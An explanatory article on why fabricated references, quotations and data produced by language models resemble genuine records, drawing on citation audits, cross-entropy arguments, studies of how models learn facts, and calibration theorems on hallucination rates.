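# Why plausible fabrications share the statistical style of genuine records

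## What is a fabricated record, and in what ways can it resemble a real one?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce references to articles that nobody wrote, quotations that nobody spoke, or measurements of patients who never existed. Researchers often call these outputs hallucinations. They tend to look right, with ordinary names, correct punctuation and numbers in the usual range. A *record* is a structured item that someone can check against the world, such as a reference, an attributed quotation or a row of data. Its parts, such as author, title and year, are its *fields*. A *fabrication* is a record or field produced by a model that corresponds to nothing real, and the term doesn't imply intent.

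One such record appeared in a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference on artificial intelligence. It lists an article by Alex Brown and James Wilson called "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", published in the *Journal of Software Engineering* in 2023. In *GhostCite*, an audit of references in computer-science papers, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) searched for the article in Google Scholar, the computer-science index DBLP and other large databases, and did not find it. They judge from the record's appearance that a language model wrote it, which is reasonable, although nobody observed it being written.

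Each field gives a reader some reason to believe it. The surnames are among the most common in the United States, with Brown ranked fourth and Wilson fourteenth in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Then and Now*, a comparison of the 1790 and 2020 censuses. James is among the five most common first names, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026). Such names wouldn't look odd on an English-language article, and a search for them turns up plenty of real people. But they may be a little too ordinary, because computer science authors come from all over the world, and Xu and colleagues treat the generic names as a warning sign.

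The title describes a real line of research. Watermarking source code means hiding a mark in a program so that its owner can later prove where it came from. *Towards Tracing Code Provenance with Code Watermarking* (2023) presents one system for this. *Towards Code Watermarking with Dual-Channel Transformations* (2023) presents another, and motivates it with the example of a plagiarist who copies open-source code, changes it slightly and passes it on. The phrase "source code protection" describes this aim. The field also uses the word "adaptive". In *PromptMark* (2026), a language model chooses the first letters of variable names and comments from an "adaptive green list". The year fits too, since the first two systems date from 2023 and a paper from 2025 could easily cite work of that age.

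The journal's name is almost the same as those of several real ones, including the *Journal of Software Engineering and Applications* and the *Journal of Software Engineering Research and Development*, which SpringerOpen describes in *About this journal*. A reader who half remembers either will accept the shorter title. The reference also lacks a volume, page numbers and a DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article). Real bibliographies often omit these details too, and omitting them leaves fewer details that could contradict each other.

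### How a language model writes a reference

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, it works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the phrase "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and smaller values to other continuations. To generate text, a program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and runs the model again on the longer text.

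The probability of a whole reference is therefore a product, in which every token depends on the user's request and on everything the model has written so far:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | request) = p(x₁ | request) × p(x₂ | request, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | request, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model has written "Alex Brown and James". The next word is almost certainly a surname, and Wilson is a fairly likely one. Once the model has written a title about source code, a software engineering journal becomes more likely than a dentistry journal. The record's fields fit together because the model generates each one as a continuation of those before it, which it can do whether or not the article exists.

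A database stores each reference as an entry, and a query returns either a stored entry or nothing. A language model has no such entries. Training adjusts its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its predictions; Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. What a model can recall from these numbers without searching any source is its *parametric memory*. This memory can be excellent. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*, after which a good model puts a high probability on "Charles" and then on "Darwin". But a request for an article on an obscure subject triggers the same computation. The probabilities still add up to one, the model still produces a token, and there is no equivalent of an empty search result. A model can write that it knows of no such article, but it generates that sentence in the same way, and only if its tokens are probable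 enough.

Many current chatbots can also search the web. The search results become part of the text that the model continues, so it can copy a reference instead of recalling one. Copying can still introduce errors. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a feature in *Nature*, write that authors might ask a model only to format a reference list, without realizing that it has rephrased some entries, changed their DOIs or added new ones.

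### Format, marginal distribution and joint consistency

A fabrication can resemble real records in *format*, with the right fields in the right order and the right punctuation. It can also resemble them field by field, in line with each field's *marginal distribution*. This is how often each value occurs, ignoring the other fields, such as how many references in a large collection date from 2023. The most demanding resemblance is *joint consistency*, where the fields of a record fit one another as they do in real records. It depends on *conditional distributions*, which describe how often a value occurs given what is already fixed, such as the year given the topic.

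| Record | Format | Marginal distribution | Joint consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Authors, title, journal and year stand in the usual order | The surnames and years are ones that occur often in bibliographies | The volume number is right for that journal in that year |
| Quotation | Quotation marks, a speaker and a date | The remark has an ordinary length and ordinary wording | The speaker held the stated office on that date |
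| Row of patient data | Age is a whole number; blood pressure has the form 128/82 | Ages and pressures take common values | A pregnant patient is female and of childbearing age |

Only a collection of records can match a distribution. An invented patient aged 54 looks plausible if 54 is a common age in the clinic. But a thousand invented patients can each look plausible and still include the wrong share of people in their fifties.

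A set of records can match real ones in each field taken separately, even when the fields within each record don't fit together. Suppose the authors, titles, journals and years of a thousand real references are put in separate columns, and each column is shuffled independently. Every marginal distribution stays the same because each column still holds the same values, but an article on neural networks may now be dated 1931 and listed in a botany journal. The shuffle replaces the true joint distribution p(author, title, journal, year) with the product p(author) × p(title) × p(journal) × p(year). The two are equal only when the fields are independent, and in references and in medicine the fields are strongly related.

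Naddaf and Quill analyze an invented reference that is much more convincing than the Brown and Wilson one. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, volume 18, 2022. The first author really has published on single-session interventions for teenagers, and the other two have published with the first. Words from the title recur in their genuine papers. The volume number fits the year, and the page range fits the volume. The DOI begins like others from that journal but leads to no publication. A specialist could know all three authors and see nothing wrong. In the watermarking reference, by contrast, the topic, year and journal fit together, but the authors' names have no connection to the other details.

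Other fabrications fail at an identifiable point. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues), published by the detection company GPTZero, lists a hundred invented references with a comment on each. One entry gives its author as "Firstname Lastname", which is a failure of format. Another cites volume 14 of *The Journal of Trading*. Fourteen is a common volume number, but this journal has no volume 14, so the failure is one of joint consistency. In other entries, only some of the fields agree. One credits Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba with a paper called "DeepFM" at a 2015 conference. The authors, conference and year come from a real paper by those two, but the title comes from a paper by someone else.

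### Invented records, altered records and false attributions

The watermarking reference is *wholly invented*, meaning that it is not based on any single real work. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted GPTZero's hundred references into types and defined "total fabrication" as zero overlap with any real scholarly work. That definition is too strict for Ansari's own example, which has John Smith and Jane Doe publishing in a real journal of the engineering society IEEE. Invented references routinely contain real journals and real people. A more workable test is whether the fields together still identify one particular work.

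Some fabricated records are real ones with *altered fields*. A feature in *Nature* opens with an example. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, received an alert that an article in a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental article later traced the entry to a language model's suggestion, so this is one of the rarer cases where the origin is known. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, gives an example in which the title is real and the venue is correct, but every author is wrong and no paper starts on the stated page.

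Alterations of this kind are easy to make on purpose. *CiteAudit* (2026), a test set for programs that check references, alters one or more fields in each of a set of verified references by rewording the title, adding or deleting an author, changing the year, or inserting a false identifier. It keeps the file format valid so that a checking program cannot succeed by spotting broken syntax.

Some records lie between the two types. One entry on GPTZero's list has authors who mostly match one paper, a title that matches a second and an identifier that belongs to a third. Joe Shockman, who runs a company that screens references, calls these "Frankenstein" citations. Almost every part is genuine, but by the test above they count as wholly invented because no single work is the original. Ansari calls it "identifier hijacking" when a real identifier is attached to the wrong description. A reader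 who clicks the link finds a real paper and may stop checking.

In *false attribution*, the source exists and every bibliographic field is correct, but the source does not contain what the text credits to it. The classification in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) runs from non-existent references through corrupted fields to corrupted content, and the last group includes fabricated quotations and misattributed findings. A fabricated quotation attributes invented words to a real speaker and source, so the quotation itself is the fabricated record. Looking up the reference will not expose it, so someone has to read the source. The group also includes selective quotation, which is a different fault because the words are real but give a false impression.

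The same distinctions apply to patient data. A model can invent a patient, change a real patient's recorded blood pressure, or attribute a made-up average to a real trial.

Ordinary mistakes complicate the definition, because people made errors in references long before language models did. Xu and colleagues found a 2021 conference paper that cites "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". The real article has the same authors and venue but a much longer title with the abbreviations spelled out. The citing paper predates ChatGPT, so somebody probably shortened the title by hand. A language model could have produced the same line, and a reader couldn't tell from the line alone which had happened.

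Auditors have to decide which errors to count as fabrication. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counts only works that do not exist and author lists that are substantially wrong. It leaves out differences in venue or year and small variations in names, which often have innocent causes. For example, a preprint from one year may become a conference paper in the next, and either date is then defensible. As a result, an invented page number or year goes uncounted. Audits that do count such fields catch more fabrications but also more human mistakes, so figures for how common fabricated references are depend partly on which errors the auditor counts.

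### Signals inside the model

These comparisons concern finished text, but researchers can also examine the computation that produces it. A model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for that token, called the token's *hidden state* at that layer.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's hidden states. The lecture slides *NLP1 Intro to Interpretability 2025* (2025) describe probing as a way to extract information from a model's representations. One could collect hidden states for names of real researchers and for made-up names, train a probe to tell the two groups apart, and test it on names that were not in its training data. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states carry the distinction, but the probe alone cannot show whether the model uses that distinction when it writes.

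Researchers commonly score probes and other detectors by *AUROC*, the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives three fabricated references the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two genuine ones 0.6 and 0.2. The fabricated reference scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a fabricated reference with a genuine one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC measures only the ranking, so anyone using the detector must still choose a score above which to raise an alarm. Here, any threshold low enough to catch the fabricated reference at 0.4 also flags the genuine one at 0.6.

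## Why does a model learn what records look like before it learns the records?

A language model starts with random parameters, so its first predictions are useless. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, a program runs large amounts of text through the model and compares its predictions with the tokens that actually come next. The *cross-entropy loss* measures the error. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of q, its loss on that token is −log₂ q bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits, and a probability near zero gives a very large loss. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. The loss depends only on the prediction and the text, not on whether the model had enough information to predict the token.

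Suppose a model has reached the year in a reference. It has the topic to go on but knows nothing about the particular article. Write p(y) for the share of real articles on that topic that date from year y, and q(y) for the probability that the model gives that year. Its average loss is

L(q) = −Σ p(y) log₂ q(y) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the real distribution, −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which no prediction can change. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction departs from the real shares. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when q and p are the same. So a model that doesn't know the article achieves its lowest loss by giving each year a probability equal to its real share. The same holds for every other field, with p as the conditional distribution given whatever the model can use from the text so far.

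### A worked example with publication years

Papers on some topic date from 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022 in shares of 10, 20, 40 and 30 percent. A model that knows only the range gives each year 25 percent and has a loss of 2 bits. A model that knows the shares does better:

0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 1.85 bits

This is the *no-knowledge baseline*, the lowest loss a model can reach if it knows the distribution of values but nothing about individual papers. Only knowledge of individual papers can lower the loss further, and a model that knew the year of every paper would reach zero.

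A model does badly here if it commits to the single most likely year. If it gives 2021 a probability of 97 percent and each other year 1 percent, its average loss is 4 bits, because 60 percent of the papers are from other years and the loss on each of those is 6.6 bits. Any probability the model gives to a statement that the year is unknown also raises its loss, because real reference lists have a year in this position, apart from an occasional "n.d." Under further assumptions, similar reasoning gives a lower bound on how often a model must invent facts.

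The example also suggests that a model learns what records look like first because this reduces its total prediction loss more than learning any one record does. Models choose among 30,000 to 250,000 possible tokens, according to *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies. A uniform guess among 30,000 tokens has a loss of almost 15 bits. Learning that one of four years belongs in this position cuts the loss to 2 bits in every reference on the topic. Learning how often each year occurs removes another 0.15 bits per reference, or about 1,500 bits over 10,000 references. Learning the year of one particular paper removes an average of 1.85 bits each time a text cites it, or about 9 bits if five texts do.

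Average loss can therefore be low while a model still lacks many individual facts. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained the same small model on artificial biographies with both ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and coarser 4-bit arithmetic. The final losses differed by about half a percent, but the 4-bit model had to see a fact 1.32 times as often to recall it equally well.

### How sampling changes the spread

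Training determines the model's probabilities, but the text also depends on how the generating program selects from them. Chang and Bergen list the common methods. Drawing at random from the model's probabilities reproduces the real shares, if the model has learned them. A *temperature* setting T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which favors values that were already likely. *Nucleus sampling* draws only from the most likely values, keeping just enough of them to reach a chosen total probability, such as 90 percent. *Greedy* generation always takes the most likely value.

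| Year | Random draw (same as real shares) | Temperature 0.5 | Nucleus sampling at 90% | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 2020 | 20% | 13% | 22% | 0% |
| 2021 | 40% | 53% | 44% | 100% |
| 2022 | 30% | 30% | 33% | 0% |

A large set of fabricated references could then differ visibly from real ones, with 2019 missing or every paper dated 2021. In practice the difference would be smaller than the last column suggests, because authors and titles vary between references and the most likely year varies with them. The same narrowing affects names and may contribute to the small pools of names found in fabricated references.

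### When the fields fit together

Suppose each record also has a venue, and papers on this topic appear either in a journal or at a workshop first held in 2021. The workshop accounts for half of the papers from 2021, two thirds of those from 2022, and 40 percent of all the papers. A model that has learned this dependence writes the year and then samples a venue from the conditional distribution for that year. The year and venue in its fabrications are therefore consistent with each other. It never assigns a 2019 paper to the workshop, although it may not have memorized any real paper from the workshop.

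A model that has learned only that 40 percent of references overall are to the workshop would apply that share to every year. Since 30 percent of its references date from 2019 or 2020, it would place 12 percent of all its references at the workshop before the workshop existed. Training favors learning how the venue depends on the year, because this lowers the average loss on the venue from 0.97 bits to 0.68. But the model can learn this only from enough references to the workshop, and the founding year of a small venue is an obscure fact.

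This explanation fits the invented *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* reference, which has the correct volume but a dead DOI. Every real article in that volume has the same volume number and year, so a model has many chances to learn that they go together. The last part of a DOI is unique to one article, so other references do little to help a model predict it. For a more obscure journal, such as *The Journal of Trading*, a model has fewer chances to learn even the volume numbers.

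A high temperature can break a dependence that the model has mostly learned. If the model gives an impossible venue a 2 percent probability, a temperature of 2 raises that to 12.5 percent. A user can also create the problem by asking for a workshop paper from 2019, because the model then has to continue from a combination that no real record contains.

### An experiment with invented people

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues tracked this order of learning using training data in which they knew every fact. They generated fictional people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. James Frida Zhu, for example, comes from Shanghai, has a degree in statistics and lives in Cairo. Each time a person came up, a program wrote a new biography by picking a sentence template for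 each attribute, filling in the person's details and shuffling the sentences. They tested the model on templates it had not yet seen for that person, so it could not succeed by memorizing passages.

The attributes came from fixed lists, such as 100 majors and 200 universities. The program drew each value uniformly and independently, so the researchers could calculate the exact baseline loss for a model that has learned the lists but not the individual records. For majors, this baseline is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, which corresponds to guessing the right major about one time in a hundred.

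Their main model had 44 million parameters, roughly nine thousand times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B. In the standard run it trained on a population of 64,000 people and saw about 32 biographies of each. Learning went through three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, the loss fell to the no-knowledge baseline. The model had learned which values exist and where they belong.
2. The loss then stayed at the baseline, with accuracy on individuals near zero. Asked for Zhu's major, a model at this stage would give a real major with no connection to Zhu.
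3. Finally, the model began to associate people with their own attributes, and the loss dropped below the baseline.

The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to population size, from 4,000 to 256,000 people. The researchers considered two explanations. Training might get stuck for a while at a point where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, or the model might need to see the same person several times before the data show that the values belong to that person. Doubling the population doubles the time needed for those repeated encounters, so the near-linear growth supports the second explanation.

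They also examined what changes inside the model while its loss stays flat. *Attention* is the mechanism that determines how much the computation at one token draws on each earlier token. To recall Zhu's major, the model has to draw on Zhu's name when it predicts the major. Until that connection forms, training applies most of its corrections to the wrong words.

To test this, the researchers saved one model's attention patterns at different points in training, then trained a new model from scratch with the saved patterns in place of its own. Patterns from later in the plateau made learning faster, and patterns from after the plateau eliminated the plateau. But patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage the model attended mainly to the words that identify the type of attribute, such as "holds a degree in", and gave little attention to the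 name. Those words are all it needs to predict the distribution of majors. Learning what a biography looks like therefore seems to temporarily slow learning about the person. Swapping the patterns provides causal evidence, but the account of which words matter is based on correlations.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that when there are many more subjects than relations, a simplified one-layer model first learns to predict from the relation alone. Asked for the capital of France at that stage, it would name the capital of a random country. In their experiment with four relations and eight possible answers to each, the loss starts at 5 bits (log₂ 32), pauses at 3 bits (log₂ 8), and then falls to zero.

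Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, attribute the plateau to frequency. The words of a sentence template appear in many people's biographies, while any particular name appears in only a few, so training updates what the model has learned about the template far more often. They observed the plateau in the 160-million-parameter model Pythia-160M and found that the model's answers during the plateau depended almost entirely on the template.

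In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) used an even smaller model and made-up tokens to separate knowing where a fact goes from knowing which fact it is. When they spread each fact across more templates, the model took longer to recall the facts it had trained on, but it learned their positions at almost the same speed as before.

### Confident errors about unknown people

When the model began to learn individual records, it also became overconfident about people who were not in its training data. Zucchet and colleagues measured its loss on 16,000 such people. If the model had fallen back on the overall distribution for them, the loss would have stayed at the no-knowledge baseline. Shortly after the plateau ended, it rose above that baseline because the model was putting too much probability on particular wrong values. These overconfident guesses appeared together with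 real knowledge of the people in the training data, as if the new ability to look up a name also operated on names that had nothing stored under them. The model was still less confident about the people left out of the training data than about those in it.

This complicates the argument from cross-entropy, which describes the best a model can do and doesn't guarantee that a trained model does it. But a collection of fabricated records can still resemble the real ones when the model is overconfident about each record. In the publication-year example, a model might give one year 97 percent and each of the other three 1 percent for every unfamiliar paper. Its favored year might vary across papers in line with the real shares but have no connection to each paper's true date. Its loss would then be about 4.7 bits, far worse than the baseline. Yet a random draw for each of many papers would give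 the four years in shares of about 11, 20, 39 and 30 percent, almost the same as the real ones. Even greedy generation would reproduce the shares in this case, because the favored year already varies from paper to paper.

The experiment measured loss and confidence, so it doesn't show how closely trained models come to this case. It also cannot test whether a model produces attributes that fit together, because the attributes were independent by design, so a biography of someone born in Shanghai who works in Cairo is as likely as any other.

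### From small models to large ones

Zucchet and colleagues found the same three phases in models of up to 400 million parameters and in one with a recurrent architecture, which processes text without ordinary attention. All of these models trained only on biographies, whereas a large model trains on many kinds of text, in which some people appear millions of times and others once.

Research on natural text supports this general order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, the probabilities the models gave to words reflected how common each word is overall. Later they reflected how often each word follows the previous one, and then how often it follows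 longer and longer sequences. This is a progression from marginal to conditional distributions, although the study tested words in ordinary sentences, not the fields of records.

Individual facts can follow a similar course. *LensLapse* (2026), a browser tool for inspecting saved checkpoints, tracks a model's predictions for the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". The probability of "Tokyo" stays near zero until about step 1,000, and "Tokyo" becomes the top prediction at step 8,000. In between, the probability of the common word "the" rises and falls.

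The evidence from the largest model comes from a different task. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked OLMo-2, a family of openly documented models with up to 32 billion parameters, questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At the largest model's earliest checkpoint, the frequency of each name in the training text was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions in which the model had to pick the smaller value, where the more common name is usually wrong. Later the model tended to favor the name in a particular position in the question, and on some tasks it eventually learned to compare the real values.

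Chan and colleagues also altered the training data for models with 163 million parameters. When they made all countries about equally common in the text, the models relied much less on frequency early in training. The researchers could not alter the data for the larger models, so the only evidence there is that the phases appear in the same order.

The relation between population size and plateau length is less likely to carry over. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed artificial biographies into ordinary web text. When biographies made up 20 percent of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters remembered almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. With a larger share of biographies, the same model began to learn them. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity,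 which training allocates to whatever reduces total loss the most. A small model may therefore never get past the plateau for rare facts.

Lu and Zhang also mixed biographies into web text, but their small model learned many facts after 10 to 100 exposures and rarely learned those it saw eight times or fewer. The difference may be due to how densely the facts occur. Gu and colleagues' 3,000 exposures were spread over 512 billion tokens, or about six per billion, while Lu and Zhang trained on one billion tokens in total. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and training settings, but it suggests that the number of mentions alone does not determine whether a model will remember a fact. Gu and colleagues also found that larger models need a smaller share of biographies in the mixture, so the small models' figures don't transfer directly to a commercial system.

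In natural text, a model may therefore be past the plateau for famous people and still on it for obscure ones. Zucchet and colleagues found that mentioning some people more often than others can shorten the plateau, apparently because the frequently mentioned people help the model develop the mechanism for recall. The rare ones then take longer to learn. *LMEnt* (2025), which presents tools for tracing facts back to training text, tests a model with about a billion parameters every 20,000 steps. The model recalled frequent facts better, and it kept learning some facts and forgetting others throughout training. *ContinuousBench* (2026) describes a similar overlap, in which a model learns the format of answers while it gradually learns facts about individual entities.

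### What fine-tuning changes

After pretraining, developers *fine-tune* a model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples or with rewards for good answers. This can damage its knowledge of individual records. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, it lost much of what it knew about the original ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns barely changed, which suggests that the training damaged the stored facts more than the mechanism for recalling them. In a comparable test by Wang and colleagues, Pythia-160M learned 20,000 new people, and its accuracy on the first token of the original people's attributes fell from about 95 percent after pretraining to about 9 percent. The new biographies had the same form as the old ones, so this training would have kept reinforcing the form while it overwrote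 the facts.

Fine-tuning also influences how a model answers when it doesn't know. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that a model learns a "blind guess" from the fine-tuning examples that lie beyond its knowledge. It cannot work out the right answer to each of these examples, so it lowers its loss by learning a single distribution of answers that serves for all of them:

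P_unf = argmin over P of Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, and sᵢ is the training target for example i. When the loss L is cross-entropy, the solution is the distribution of answers among those examples, as it was for the publication years.

The researchers tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, using multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. In one version of the training data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C. On trivia questions, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training examples with "I don't know", and the model increasingly gave that reply as test questions became less familiar. When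 they attached the same number of "I don't know" labels to examples at random, the model's replies no longer depended on how familiar the question was.

Rewards had a similar effect. One scheme gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, which is better than the −3 for abstaining, and the model guessed more as questions became less familiar. When abstaining earned 0 instead, the model abstained more.

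If the idea extends to references, a model trained on complete references it could not have known would learn to produce complete references when it knows nothing. This is an extrapolation, because Kang and colleagues tested short answers from a small model released in 2023. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) points to another possible effect of this stage. It follows a Qwen3 model on 1,955 questions linked to hallucinations that the model generated during training. The model's average score on these questions rose from about 65 to 75 over the first six checkpoints, and scores generally increased after the model had produced the related hallucination. But for the hallucinations it produced last, the score had already risen from about 65 to 78 beforehand, so the model repeating its own errors cannot explain the whole increase.

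## Must a model that matches its training data invent facts?

A model that spreads its probability over values it cannot determine will sometimes generate false ones. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) showed that, under certain assumptions, a model that matches its training distribution in a fairly weak sense must generate falsehoods at a rate of at least about the fraction of facts that appear only once in its training data.

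The theorem's setting is meant to be as favorable to the model as possible. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the world doesn't change, and no prompt is misleading. The facts are *arbitrary*, meaning that no rule connects them. An example is what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, where and why. The theorem doesn't cover *systematic* facts such as 572 < 120,523, whose rule a model could learn from other examples.

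### Calibration and monofacts

A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to whole statements instead of tokens, because people can word the same fact in many ways. Let p(y) be the probability of statement y in real text and g(y) its probability in the model's output. Sort the statements into groups, so that the model gives every statement in a group B the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in each group,

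g(y) = p(B) / |B|

Here p(B) is the real probability of the whole group and |B| is the number of statements in it. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 lunch statements a probability of 1/2,000. It is calibrated if these statements together make up half of the real text, even if ten true statements account for all of that half and the other 990 are false. This requirement is so weak that a model that gives every possible statement the same probability also meets it. *Miscalibration* is the distance between the model's probabilities and these group averages, on a scale from 0 to 1.

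A *monofact* is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. Suppose ten documents state five facts, one of them four times, another three times and the rest once each. Three of the ten documents state a monofact, so the monofact share is 3/10. This share estimates the *missing mass*, the probability that the next document from the same source will state a fact absent from the training data, because if one of the ten documents is removed at random, the chance that none of the other nine states the same fact is exactly 30 percent. Ten documents are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of documents n grows.

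The simplest form of the theorem holds for at least 99 percent of training sets:

rate of false statements ≥ monofact share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n

The ratio compares the number of true statements with the number of plausible false ones. With a million documents, one true statement for every million plausible false ones, and a monofact share of 50 percent, a perfectly calibrated model generates a false statement at least 49 percent of the time.

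The proof first shows that a calibrated model must give unseen statements roughly the same total probability as they have in real text. Almost all unseen statements are false, and nothing in the training data indicates which few are true, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala also constructed a calibrated model that repeats training facts most of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. Its error rate is no higher than the monofact share, so the lower bound cannot be much higher.

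### When unseen truths and falsehoods look alike

The proof depends on an assumption called *regularity*. Write F for the set of true statements and U for the statements absent from the training data. The first part of the assumption is that, for any two statements y and y′ in U,

Pr(y ∈ F | training data) = Pr(y′ ∈ F | training data)

Under regularity, someone who had memorized the entire training set and reasoned perfectly from it would still consider every unseen statement equally likely to be true. Unseen statements also have equal expected frequencies. Regularity formalizes the resemblance between fabricated and genuine records, because the wording of an unseen statement, the names in it and the fit between its fields are no evidence of whether it is true.

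Real records are less uniform. Someone who has read what a person ate for lunch on Tuesday knows that other accounts of that lunch are false, and a model that has learned that *The Journal of Trading* has no volume 14 can rule out every reference to it. A relaxed version of regularity allows for this. It requires only that no unseen statement is more than r times as likely to be true as the average one. The term with the ratio of facts to falsehoods is then multiplied by r.

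If only one unseen reference in a thousand has fields that fit together, and all of those are equally likely to be real, then r is 1,000. With one real reference per billion false ones, the term is still only 0.0003. So a model doesn't escape the bound by learning which fields fit together, because it would still have to pick out the few real references from a huge number of consistent inventions. The bound fails when facts are predictable, such as what someone has for lunch if they eat the same meal in the same place every day.

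"True" also has a narrow meaning here. Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation* that a fact in this theory is any statement that the source of the training text can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia counts as inventing whenever it writes something that Wikipedia lacks, even if the statement is correct.

Das and Srivastava also asked whether a model could avoid inventing by giving up calibration. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements, g(U) the probability that the model says something new, and g(H) the probability that it says something false. They proved that, with at least 99 percent probability,

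g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − 100K/|U|)

With a thousand truths and a billion unseen statements, at least 99.99 percent of the model's new statements will be false. A model that spreads its probability over many new statements puts most of it on false ones, and a model that concentrates it on a few has no way to pick the true ones. Miscalibration therefore helps only if it makes the model repeat statements it has seen. For example, the overconfident guesses about unknown people in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment were miscalibrated but still wrong.

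On these assumptions, a model could hardly ever discover anything. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, and note that language models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, while their study was under way. One could reply that mathematics is systematic and so outside the theorem. Uzunoglu and colleagues answer that many discoveries fall between the two categories, because they start as guesses that the evidence supports but doesn't settle.

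Their revised theory adds a *frontier* of unseen statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true given the training data. The ratio of discoveries to inventions on the frontier lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every statement there has a 10 percent chance of being true, a model makes nine inventions for each discovery. The revised theory seems closer to how records work, since an unseen article's volume number is much easier to infer than its DOI.

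### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, took a more general approach by comparing writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are randomly chosen errors. A classifier has to label each item as valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as the classifier if it accepts a statement whenever its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They proved that

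err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_iiv is the share of "is it valid" test items the model mislabels, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts with their total probability in real text.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to mislabel an item. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The same error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there. If the classifier rejects a valid statement, the model has given it too little probability. A calibrated model still assigns the correct total probability to all items below the threshold, so errors must receive most of the missing probability.

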